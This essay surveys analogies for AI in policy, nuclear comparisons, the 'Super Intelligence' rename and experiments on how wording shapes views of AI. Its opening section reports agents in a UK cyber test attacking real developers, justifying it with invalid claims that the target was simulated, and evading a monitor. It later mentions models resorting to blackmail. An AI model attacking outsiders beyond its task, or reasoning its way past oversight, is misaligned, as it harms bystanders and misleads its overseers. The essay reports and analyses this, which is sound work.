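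### Findings that fit none of the images

The oddest finding is how bad the models' reasons were for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked. Models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers have those, and some timestamps from 2026, though that was the correct year. In a few answers, Mythos 5 cited something it had posted itself. It also argued that a legitimate exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise.

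All 15 kinds of argument favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so the researchers rule out a lack of ability as the cause and call the pattern a form of "motivated reasoning". This behaviour doesn't fit the analogy of a virus, which has no need to justify itself, or of an alien with a secret plan, which would have no need to persuade itself that its victims were imaginary. Anthropic's charge of dishonesty fits the fake accounts well, but less so if the model had first misled itself.

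The models often gave no excuse for attacking. In the reconstruction of the incident, they explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. This looks more like carelessness than malice or a hidden aim.

The differences between models also don't fit easily into any general picture of "AI". In the simulated challenges, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60 percent to 0.3 percent between two successive versions of Mythos. Among OpenAI's models it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's behaviour is hard to interpret because it usually said that its results were fake. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when that model gave up on an attack it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mostly said that the attack would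 be harmful or out of scope. An assessor who knew only the attack rates would have thought GPT-5.5 more scrupulous than Sol.

Some of the causes had nothing to do with the kind of mind the model has. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going out of bounds, though it also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were adequate. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with incidents at several AI companies and said they all shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". People who see AI as an ordinary tool would probably have looked first at this failure and at the staff who ran the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted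 real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

A better comparison for the bad reasoning might be an employee who has to meet a target and decides that an inconvenient rule doesn't apply. This analogy has to pass the same test as the others. People form such convenient beliefs because they want the reward and want to think well of themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, which would supply something like the first motive. If they are right, a supervisor who relies on a model's own account of its reasons will miss the cases that matter most. Anthropic had already found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning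 made its actions look justified. But the researchers call their evidence for the role of training indirect. Checking that role would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, which the institute did not have.

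## Analogies in AI policy

Even a poor analogy can end up in a law. Analogies are common in speeches, bills, court rulings and executive orders, which anyone can look up. These documents show that somebody used an analogy, but they rarely show that it changed the decision, because politicians often choose an analogy after they have chosen the policy.

### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

*AI is Like…*, a review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 55 analogies into five groups by what they describe: AI's essence, or what it is (a brain, a black box, an alien); its operation, or how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"); people's relation to it (a tool, an animal, a slave); its function, or what people use it for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity); and its impact, or its side effects (a pollutant, a source of legal uncertainty).

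The review lists what each analogy emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI an alien draws attention to deception, and calling it a tool, to reliability. Comparing it to an animal raises the question of who is responsible when it hurts someone, which the law has long had to address in the case of dogs. None of the analogies likens AI to a fast civilisation, probably because the review dates from 2023, a year before Amodei wrote about a country of geniuses.

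Several entries are hardly analogies. "Driver of global catastrophic or existential risk" is a prediction, and "autonomous system" is a plain description. The policy implications are interpretations of what each phrase suggests, not a record of what officials did after hearing it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says a June 2026 US executive order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". Both frames are close to entries on the list. The order tells agencies to protect government computers against attacks that use AI, and to work with companies on security. But officials could have reached that policy without any analogy, just by noticing that AI helps people break into computers.

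### Where a metaphor could matter

According to the review, metaphors can shape policy at five stages: when people develop a technology, when researchers study its effects, when governments decide which problems deserve attention, when they choose between policies, and when legislators and judges make or apply the law.

One of its examples for the development stage is Soviet computing. In the early 1950s an anti-American campaign condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers came to see computers as "tools to think with". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, four years after the United States began a billion-dollar programme to build "machines that think". Politics explains much of this difference.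 The same campaign attacked genetics and linguistics, so the state might have held back AI regardless of what people compared computers to.

The evidence for the other stages is also mixed. Comparing software code to legal text seems to have encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society. Campaigners helped win bans on blinding lasers and landmines by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has been less effective in the campaign against "killer robots". Officials who call AI a product tend to favor product-safety rules, which can miss dangers that arise while a company is developing a system. In the experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, most people who read the virus version still preferred law-and-order policies.

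### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The choice of analogy could matter most in court, because judges in common-law countries decide new cases partly by comparing them with old ones. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post, so the victim of a false accusation on a forum can sue the person who posted it but usually not the forum.

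Now suppose a chatbot makes the false accusation. If a court compares the chatbot to a search engine, which points people to what others have written, the company behind it may get some of the same protection. If the court instead decides that the chatbot composes new material, the company could be responsible for every false statement. *AI is Like…* notes that this would make many chatbots much less profitable, because language models tend to make things up.

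Under Bartha's requirement, the reason for a conclusion must hold in the new case too. Search engines get protection because somebody else wrote the pages they find. That reason applies when a chatbot quotes a web page, but not when it makes up a crime. A court could therefore reasonably accept the comparison with search engines for one answer and reject it for another.

In 2023, the US Supreme Court heard two cases that could have changed how Section 230 applies to recommendation algorithms, but it avoided the issue. Even if a court ruled that a chatbot is like a search engine, that would not prove the comparison persuaded the judges. They might have decided who should be liable first and then chosen a comparison to fit. Still, a ruling is better evidence of an analogy's influence than a speech, because judges have to give reasons and later courts may have to follow them.

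### AI and the bomb

The comparison with nuclear technology has been among the most influential in proposals for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and divides them into four problem areas. Each area relies on a different part of that history, so each draws attention to different threats. Hatz does not list the threats that each comparison hides, but the differences between the two technologies suggest some.

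| Problem area | Threat it brings forward | Typical proposal | Threat it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early development of the technology | A breakthrough that arrives before anyone has made it safe | Early safety work, or international control | Power in the hands of companies rather than states |
| International security | A race between rival powers | Deterrence, and limits on who can buy chips | An AI system with aims of its own |
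| International institutions | Dangerous technology spreading in secret | Inspections and treaties | Software that anyone can copy |
| Domestic safety rules | A serious accident | Proof of safety, incident reports and liability rules | Users who cause harm deliberately with a system that works properly |

The studies of early nuclear weapons development mostly cover the years between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success, and Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because their rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it.

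Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the threat that rivals would sabotage its AI projects would deter any country from pursuing superintelligence alone. This analogy treats the danger as a contest between governments. The threat of sabotage might make a government more careful, but it wouldn't restrain an AI system that had already escaped that government's control. Nuclear warheads don't have goals or mislead inspectors, so people who compare AI to them can easily overlook misalignment.

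Critics usually object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI is a general-purpose technology, used throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are one class of weapon. A government can ban anyone from owning a warhead without disrupting hospitals or banks. Critics add that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger.

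Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is useful even without close similarity. It provides concepts that researchers can adapt. One group combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races and found that investment in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. The comparison also shows what to avoid. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably fail for the same reason. Finally, nuclear history makes radical ideas more respectable. Anyone ridiculed for suggesting international control of AI can point out that the physicist Niels Bohr took a similar idea to Churchill and Roosevelt.

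This is a good defence of using nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it is less convincing when it counts differences as lessons too. If policies that would work for AI and policies that wouldn't both count as lessons, the comparison can't fail, and neither could one with aviation or medicine. The choice of works probably also favoured the analogy, because Hatz left out articles that discussed it without making recommendations for AI. Anyone who simply concluded that the analogy was useless is therefore likely to be missing.

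The comparison between computer chips and uranium is stronger because it gives a specific reason why restricting supply could work. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, so governments control the supply. Training the most capable AI models likewise takes large numbers of advanced chips, which come from few suppliers. But every new bomb needs more material, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for controlling chips, acknowledge this difference and also note that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. The comparison therefore supports limits on who can train a powerful model, but it is little help once somebody has stolen or published one.

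Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed avoid calling competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many peaceful uses. Governments are less careful with the word "race". The November 2025 order that created the Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in science, begins by placing the country "in a race for global technology dominance" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). Describing AI development as a race makes slowing down to check for danger look like losing. But governments also fund science without a rival, so the wording alone can't show that this programme needed one.

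### Extinction in speeches and laws

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, think that dramatic stories about AI have too much influence on policy. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers treated AI as humanity's rival, assumed that it would become conscious, or attached precise probabilities to guesses. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues also object to the name of a difficult test for language models, "Humanity's Last Exam", which makes it sound as if a model that passes will finish us off. (An earlier name was "Humanity's Last Stand".)

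They worry that these stories distract politicians from present harms, such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. As evidence that the stories have reached government, they cite Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated to the European Parliament a warning from AI experts and public figures that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill about AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the experts' warning, helped draft the bill.

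Both examples show that the idea reached lawmakers, but neither shows much effect on the choice of policy. The Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before the speech, and Hatz describes the Act as drawing on product-safety law. The Californian bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm, as laws on cars and medicines ordinarily do, but the governor rejected it. A third example is odd because Bareis and colleagues name the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known opponents of such fears, among those who moved existential risk to the centre of American policy.

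Hatz's nuclear review partly answers the complaint by Bareis and colleagues that writers on AI risk ignore politics and infrastructure, since many of the works it covers are about chip supplies, treaties and regulators, though Hatz was not replying to them. The two reviews probably look so different because they drew on different literatures. Bareis and colleagues took only peer-reviewed papers, which they found in September 2024 by searching for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", while Hatz included preprints and policy reports. Their search also came before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems, which make it harder to call loss of control pure speculation. But Bareis and colleagues are right that a forecast of catastrophe should explain where the AI system gets its chips and electricity.

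The claim that concern about extinction is a distraction needs evidence that it displaced attention to something else. The AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition and places duties on companies that develop the most powerful models, so at least one legislature dealt with both.

### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order changed almost nothing else. Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake". The new label also applies to systems such as spam filters, which are not what researchers mean by "superintelligence".

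Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" applies the term even to spam filters. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until Congress passes one, the label changes almost nothing except how AI is framed.

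It has changed some official language. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now calls the Genesis Mission an "SI-for-Science initiative", though the order that created it was about AI. Giella found that agencies had mostly complied but often mixed the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. The public seems to have kept it too. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports that "artificial intelligence" was the more common Google search in all 50 states.

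There seems to be no evidence that the new label has changed anyone's views of AI or the policies they support. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé predicts that the label will backfire, because if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" should frighten them more. This is plausible but appears to be untested. The same article mentions a poll in which 25 percent of voters were satisfied with Trump's approach to AI and 58 percent were dissatisfied. That poll measured opinions of the president and didn't compare people who had heard the new label with those who had heard the old one.

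The label could still cause legal problems, because courts often give words their ordinary meaning and "super intelligence" now has two. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, presumably without meaning to include simple AI systems such as spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, has said Congress will use "SI" only for language models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence. If Congress does that and the agencies follow the president's order, a law about "SI" and the official guidance on it could refer to different things.

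## Experiments that change how an AI is described

Experiments can show whether a description changed people's judgments, which speeches and court rulings rarely do. Researchers write two versions of a text that differ in one respect, randomly assign each person to read one, and ask everyone the same questions. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the text caused the difference.

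### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiment of this kind is about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime figures, including a rise from 330 murders a year to more than 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

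Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students' proposals for crime followed the same pattern, though much less uniformly. Enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, was proposed by 74 percent of those who read that crime was a beast and 56 percent of those who read that it was a virus. The rest wanted social reform, such as better schools. Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor had influenced them. Most pointed to the statistics, which can't explain the difference because everyone saw the same ones.

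Eighteen percentage points is a lot for a few words. To compare results from different scales, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{SD}$$

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap in the crime experiment converts to roughly 0.4.

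In later experiments in the same paper, a single word was enough to change what people proposed. When the report said only that crime was a "beast" ravaging the city, 71 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 54 percent when the word was "virus." The difference disappeared when the word wasn't used to describe crime. When people first wrote down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, 64 and 65 percent proposed enforcement. So people were not merely reacting to a frightening word, which fits Gentner's account of analogy.

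The position of the metaphor mattered too. In another version, people chose which part of the problem to investigate. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 percent of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. The metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think a metaphor shapes how people understand what they read next. If so, someone who hears that AI is an alien mind before reading test results might interpret them differently from someone who hears it afterwards.

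### The trouble with repeating it

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) raised three objections to the crime experiments. The experiments had no version without a metaphor, so they couldn't show whether the beast metaphor had increased support for enforcement or the virus metaphor had reduced it. The experimenters hadn't asked participants for their views beforehand. And the report in which only one word differed between versions contained many other metaphors, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened", which could have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds.

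They ran four experiments of their own, adding a version that called crime simply a "problem" and versions without the supporting metaphors. None of the four showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three were too small to rule out a small effect, so the last included 1,026 Americans. Enforcement was the first choice of 53 percent of those who read about a beast, 55 percent of those who read about a virus and 56 percent of those who read about a problem. In the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after people read about the crime wave, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read.

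Steen and colleagues had people rank five policies, while students in the 2011 study answered an open question. A list shows people options that a metaphor might otherwise keep them from considering. But this can't fully explain the different results, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also found an effect with lists. In their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the effect appeared even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they reported that opinion on crime had shifted overall but that the metaphors still had some influence.

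One team has repeatedly found the effect, while another looked hard for it and didn't find it. The metaphor probably changes some people's answers under some conditions, but 18 points is likely near the top of the range. The 2011 result is a disputed finding about a different subject, so it doesn't prove that images of AI drive AI policy.

### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues ran the most direct tests of how the description of an AI system affects how threatening people find it. They wanted to separate autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), two traits that films and news stories usually combine. After three pilot studies on what these words mean to ordinary people, they ran four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults.

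All participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations, solves problems and looks things up. In the first experiment, half read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently. When a cool breeze came in, it switched itself on and set aside its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off through the breeze until someone needed a calculation. In the second experiment, one version of Corion was sentient and took intense pleasure in the breeze, while the other felt nothing. The last two experiments varied both traits, so Corion had independence and sentience, only one of them, or neither.

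All participants then read about Corion's day at work, when the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. Three of these questions measured perceived harm, such as whether AI may harm future generations, and three measured support for banning advanced kinds of AI.

| Experiment | People | Trait | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
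|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Higher ($d$ = 0.28) | No clear change |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Higher ($d$ = 0.32) | Higher ($d$ = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | Higher (about 1% of variance) | No clear change |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No clear change | Lower (about 1% of variance) |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | Higher (0.3% of variance) | No clear change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No clear change | No clear change |

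Describing the AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments, but only slightly. A $d$ of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. In the largest experiment, the version people read accounted for 0.3 percent of the variation in their answers, which is equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.1, and the result was barely statistically significant.

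People believed the description. In the first experiment, they rated Corion's autonomy at an average of 12 out of 100 in one group and 75 in the other ($d$ = 3.2). A huge difference in what people thought of one AI system therefore produced only a small difference in how dangerous they thought AI was. This is less surprising given that Corion used its autonomy to read about the weather. An assistant that switched itself on and copied itself to another company's servers would probably have worried people more, but the experiment would then have tested the effect of misbehaviour as well as autonomy.

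In the first experiment, describing an AI as autonomous also increased agreement with statements about treating AIs well, such as that they deserve respectful treatment ($d = 0.44$). This effect was larger than the effect on perceived harm.

### Why worry did not become support for bans

People who saw more harm in AI also tended to support bans. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.58 in all four experiments, which is strong for opinions of this kind. Yet describing an AI as autonomous led people to see more harm in it without clearly raising their support for bans in any experiment. Part of the reason may be that the increase in perceived harm was small and could produce only a smaller increase in support for bans. It may also be that seeing harm in AI doesn't cause support for bans, and that something else, such as a general distrust of technology, causes both.

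The choice of bans also limits what the results show. The bans included one on developing AI-enhanced humans and one on developing sentient AI. (Leaving out the question about sentience did not change the results.) Neither ban is an obvious response to an assistant that turns itself on. Someone alarmed by that might want a reliable off switch, or a rule that a person must approve changes to the assistant's goals, but the researchers didn't ask about either. The experiments therefore show that describing one AI as autonomous doesn't make people want to ban advanced AI, but it could still change their views on other policies.

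Some evidence points the other way. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous increased both the threat people perceived and their support for halting robotics research. That policy at least addressed the technology participants had just read about.

### Why sentience gave three different answers

Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no effect on it in the fourth. It raised perceived harm only in the second. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read about a sentient machine assume that it also makes its own decisions. In the second experiment, which gave no information about autonomy, participants rated the sentient Corion as much more autonomous ($d$ = 1.64). In the third and fourth, all participants were told whether Corion was autonomous, so they had less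 to assume. If this explanation is right, people saw the sentient Corion as harmful mostly because they assumed it was autonomous.

The explanation works reasonably well for perceived harm but doesn't explain why support for bans fell in the third experiment. Pauketat and colleagues mention that ChatGPT had come out by then, and that the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" may have confused people who thought the two went together. They removed the labels for the fourth experiment, and the drop disappeared. The drop may also have been due to chance, since it was barely statistically significant and the experiments measured many things.

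Pauketat and colleagues found that sentience had a larger average effect across all their measures ($d$ = 0.90) than autonomy did ($d$ = 0.70). That average includes ratings of Corion's mind and views on how people should treat AI, where sentience had its biggest effects, so it doesn't show that people fear a sentient AI more than an autonomous one. Autonomy influenced perceived harm more reliably than sentience did.

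### The same articles in human and mechanical terms

Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" assume that the phrases change what people believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using explainers, news features and company announcements like those people actually read. One set of articles was about language models and the other was about recommendation systems, which choose what Netflix or Amazon suggests. They edited each set into two versions with the same content.

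The human-like version of one article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. The researchers made sentences more human-like by using a verb that usually describes people, such as "crafts" instead of "produces", or by making the AI the one doing the work. To make a sentence less human-like, they reversed these changes and wrote that people use the AI to produce something.

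Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants, 718 of whom had read one of the four edited packets. They measured 13 outcomes. Three were about who is responsible when AI causes harm (the user, the developer or the AI itself), and seven were about whether AI will replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company. The other three were whether humans will lose control of AI, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society.

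An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but that failure isn't evidence that the effect is absent. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if there is an effect than if there is none:

$$BF_{10}=\frac{P(\text{results}\mid\text{effect})}{P(\text{results}\mid\text{no effect})}$$

The inverse of the Bayes factor measures the evidence for no effect. Hou and colleagues treat the evidence as inconclusive if both the factor and its inverse are below 3, moderate if either is above 3, and strong if either is above 10.

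Combining the data for both technologies gave moderate evidence that human-like wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between about 4 and 9, including about 7 for loss of control. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

That result is less firm for language models, which matter more to the debate about AI threat than film recommendations do. The language-model packets alone gave a factor of only 1.9 in favor of no effect on views about loss of control, which is inconclusive. Relative to where people had started, agreement that humans might lose control was about a tenth of a point higher on a five-point scale after the human-like version. That difference could easily be chance, but a small real effect would be about the same size.

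### How small an effect could they have missed?

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. A result near zero is strong evidence of no effect if they expected a large one, but weak evidence either way if they expected a tiny one. Hou and colleagues set the typical expected effect at one-eighth of the width of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale, then repeated the analysis with larger and smaller values.

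They describe the results as generally consistent, which is true of the direction, since most outcomes still leaned towards no effect. But when they halved the expected effect, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. They did not report the same check for the two combined. Their data are good evidence that one reading of human-like prose doesn't shift opinion by half a point, but much weaker evidence against a shift of a tenth of a point.

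Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects may exist and could build up, because people see such language every day. Their experiment can't test for this buildup and may even be a poor guide to it, since 89 percent of participants had already used a chatbot and nearly all must have read human-like descriptions of AI before. If those descriptions had already shaped their views, reading seven more pages in the same style may have had little further effect.

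### The alarming packet

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited extracts on the dangers of AI, including an interview with Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's report on models that resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether a single session of reading could change opinions at all. The reading made people's views of AI's effect on society more negative by 0.4 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

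Participants did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI, even though they had just read about goal drift and blackmail. This is probably because the questions changed. Before the reading, participants considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in all five groups, most likely because the later statements were harder to accept. A test that only compares each person's answers before and after can't separate this effect from any real change in worry.

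Comparing the groups avoids the problem, because everyone got the same statements. The five groups began within 0.06 points of each other. Afterwards, readers of the alarming packet agreed about 0.2 points more than readers of the language-model packet, who agreed about 0.4 points more than readers of the recommendation-system packet. Hou and colleagues did not test these differences, and the first rests on fewer than a hundred readers of the alarming packet. But more than 700 people read the other packets, so the second difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

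This second difference is larger than any that the wording produced on the same question. People who had just spent half an hour thinking about Netflix were less inclined to believe that AI might escape human control than people who had been thinking about language models, even though both groups were asked about "AI systems". What they had in mind when they heard that phrase seems to have mattered more than whether the articles described AI in human terms, but this is only suggestive because the articles also differed in other ways.

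Participants also wrote a few sentences describing a picture of a person chatting with a chatbot, and another AI model counted the human-like phrases. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that readers of the alarming packet used more such phrases afterwards, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own standard. Either the number or the word "strong" is wrong, and the finding deserves little weight until one of them is corrected. Participants also described a different picture after the reading than before it, which might have changed their language.

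### Changing only the label

A single label should have less effect than a whole packet of human-like prose, which itself has little. Hou and colleagues cite two experiments that mostly support this. In 2024 Inie and colleagues found that human-like descriptions of AI products did not change how much people trusted them overall. In 2025 Dorsch and Deroy called the AI in cars either "trustworthy" or "reliable", and people's overall judgments were much the same with either word. Neither study ruled out effects on particular products or questions.

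Labels seem to matter when they change what people think they are judging. Pauketat and colleagues mention research in which people were warier of automated decisions by "AI" in general than of those in a named field such as justice or public health. Without a named field, people have to imagine what the system is for.

These results are weak evidence against the prediction that renaming AI "Super Intelligence" will frighten Americans. The new name should have about as much effect as swapping "reliable" for "trustworthy" if people treat it as a slogan, but it could have more if they take "super" as information about what the systems can do. A polling company could test this cheaply by using each name in half of its interviews.

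### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whole images of AI. It used three videos of under five minutes that shared a narrator, an introduction and a basic account of how language models learn. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered which tasks they suit, and the last presented them as possible companions with intentions. In November 2024, 470 Americans without expertise in AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

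The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76 on a seven-point scale. Viewers credited the models with more thought and emotion, but not with more hunger or tiredness. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five of the 40 capacities that the video had mentioned. Viewers had therefore inferred traits that the video hadn't mentioned, as people do with an analogy.

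The companion video led people to see more of a mind in the models, but not to trust them more. Trust in the models' answers averaged 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on the mental capacities people saw, perhaps because most people already thought of the models as machines or tools. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people, the companion video again led people to see more of a mind in the models. Participants in the repeat also answered factual questions with help from a chatbot, and those who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with self-contradictory answers.

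This result is useful to anyone who wants people to check what a chatbot tells them. It suggests that describing AI as a tool has a drawback, because a video that does so may encourage people to rely on AI as they rely on a calculator. But Chen and colleagues did not ask whether people thought AI was dangerous, and someone can trust a chatbot's answer about scuba diving and still fear what its successors will do.

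### Facts and wording

Pauketat and colleagues found that a description can raise the threat people see, while Hou and colleagues found that it mostly makes no difference. Both findings can be right because the studies changed different things. Learning that Corion can turn itself on and change its goals gives readers information about its abilities that they should consider, whereas reading that a model "crafts" text rather than "produces" it tells them nothing new. Since the facts about Corion had a small effect on views of AI in general, it makes sense that a change of verbs had an even smaller effect or none.

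The numbers don't conflict either. The effect in the last Corion experiment was small, about the size that Hou and colleagues could have missed.

An image such as the alien mind falls somewhere between a factual claim and a choice of words. "AI is like an alien" doesn't state that AI hides its motives, but someone who takes the comparison seriously may conclude that it does. The companion video shows that people sometimes do this. Corion shows that people may accept a striking claim about one system and still hardly change their view of AI as a whole. So an image of AI probably affects people to the extent that they treat it as information, which will depend on who offers it and how much they already know.

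None of these experiments described AI as an alien mind, a new species or a fast civilisation. They also measured different outcomes from the crime experiment. Thibodeau and Boroditsky measured which remedy people preferred, not how much crime worried them. Pauketat and colleagues measured how much AI worried people and whether they would ban some of it, and Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy. An image could change what people want done without changing how worried they are.

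Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same account of an AI system, such as a description of one of the 2026 incidents, and varying only whether the opening compares the system to a virus, an alien or a country of geniuses. They would also need a version with no comparison, as Steen and colleagues insisted. Detecting a small effect among three versions would take about a thousand people. Participants would say in their own words what should be done before choosing from a list, and would rate the likelihood and severity of harm separately.

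## Experiments that change what people are told about the risk

Researchers can also keep the picture of the AI system the same and vary which danger people read about, how frightening the article is, or what argument it makes. Hou and colleagues did this with their alarming packet, but only to check their method. They chose risk-focused articles because a 2025 experiment by Palm and colleagues in *Science Communication* suggested that such framing can shape how people see AI. Other researchers have made messages about risk their main subject.

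### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

Agar and Vilaça fear that talk of superintelligence draws people's worry away from problems that deserve it, such as lost jobs, and Bareis and colleagues fear that it distracts politicians from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first experiment included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

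Hoes and Gilardi had each participant read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another's were about AI's benefits. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the topic would differ between these groups.

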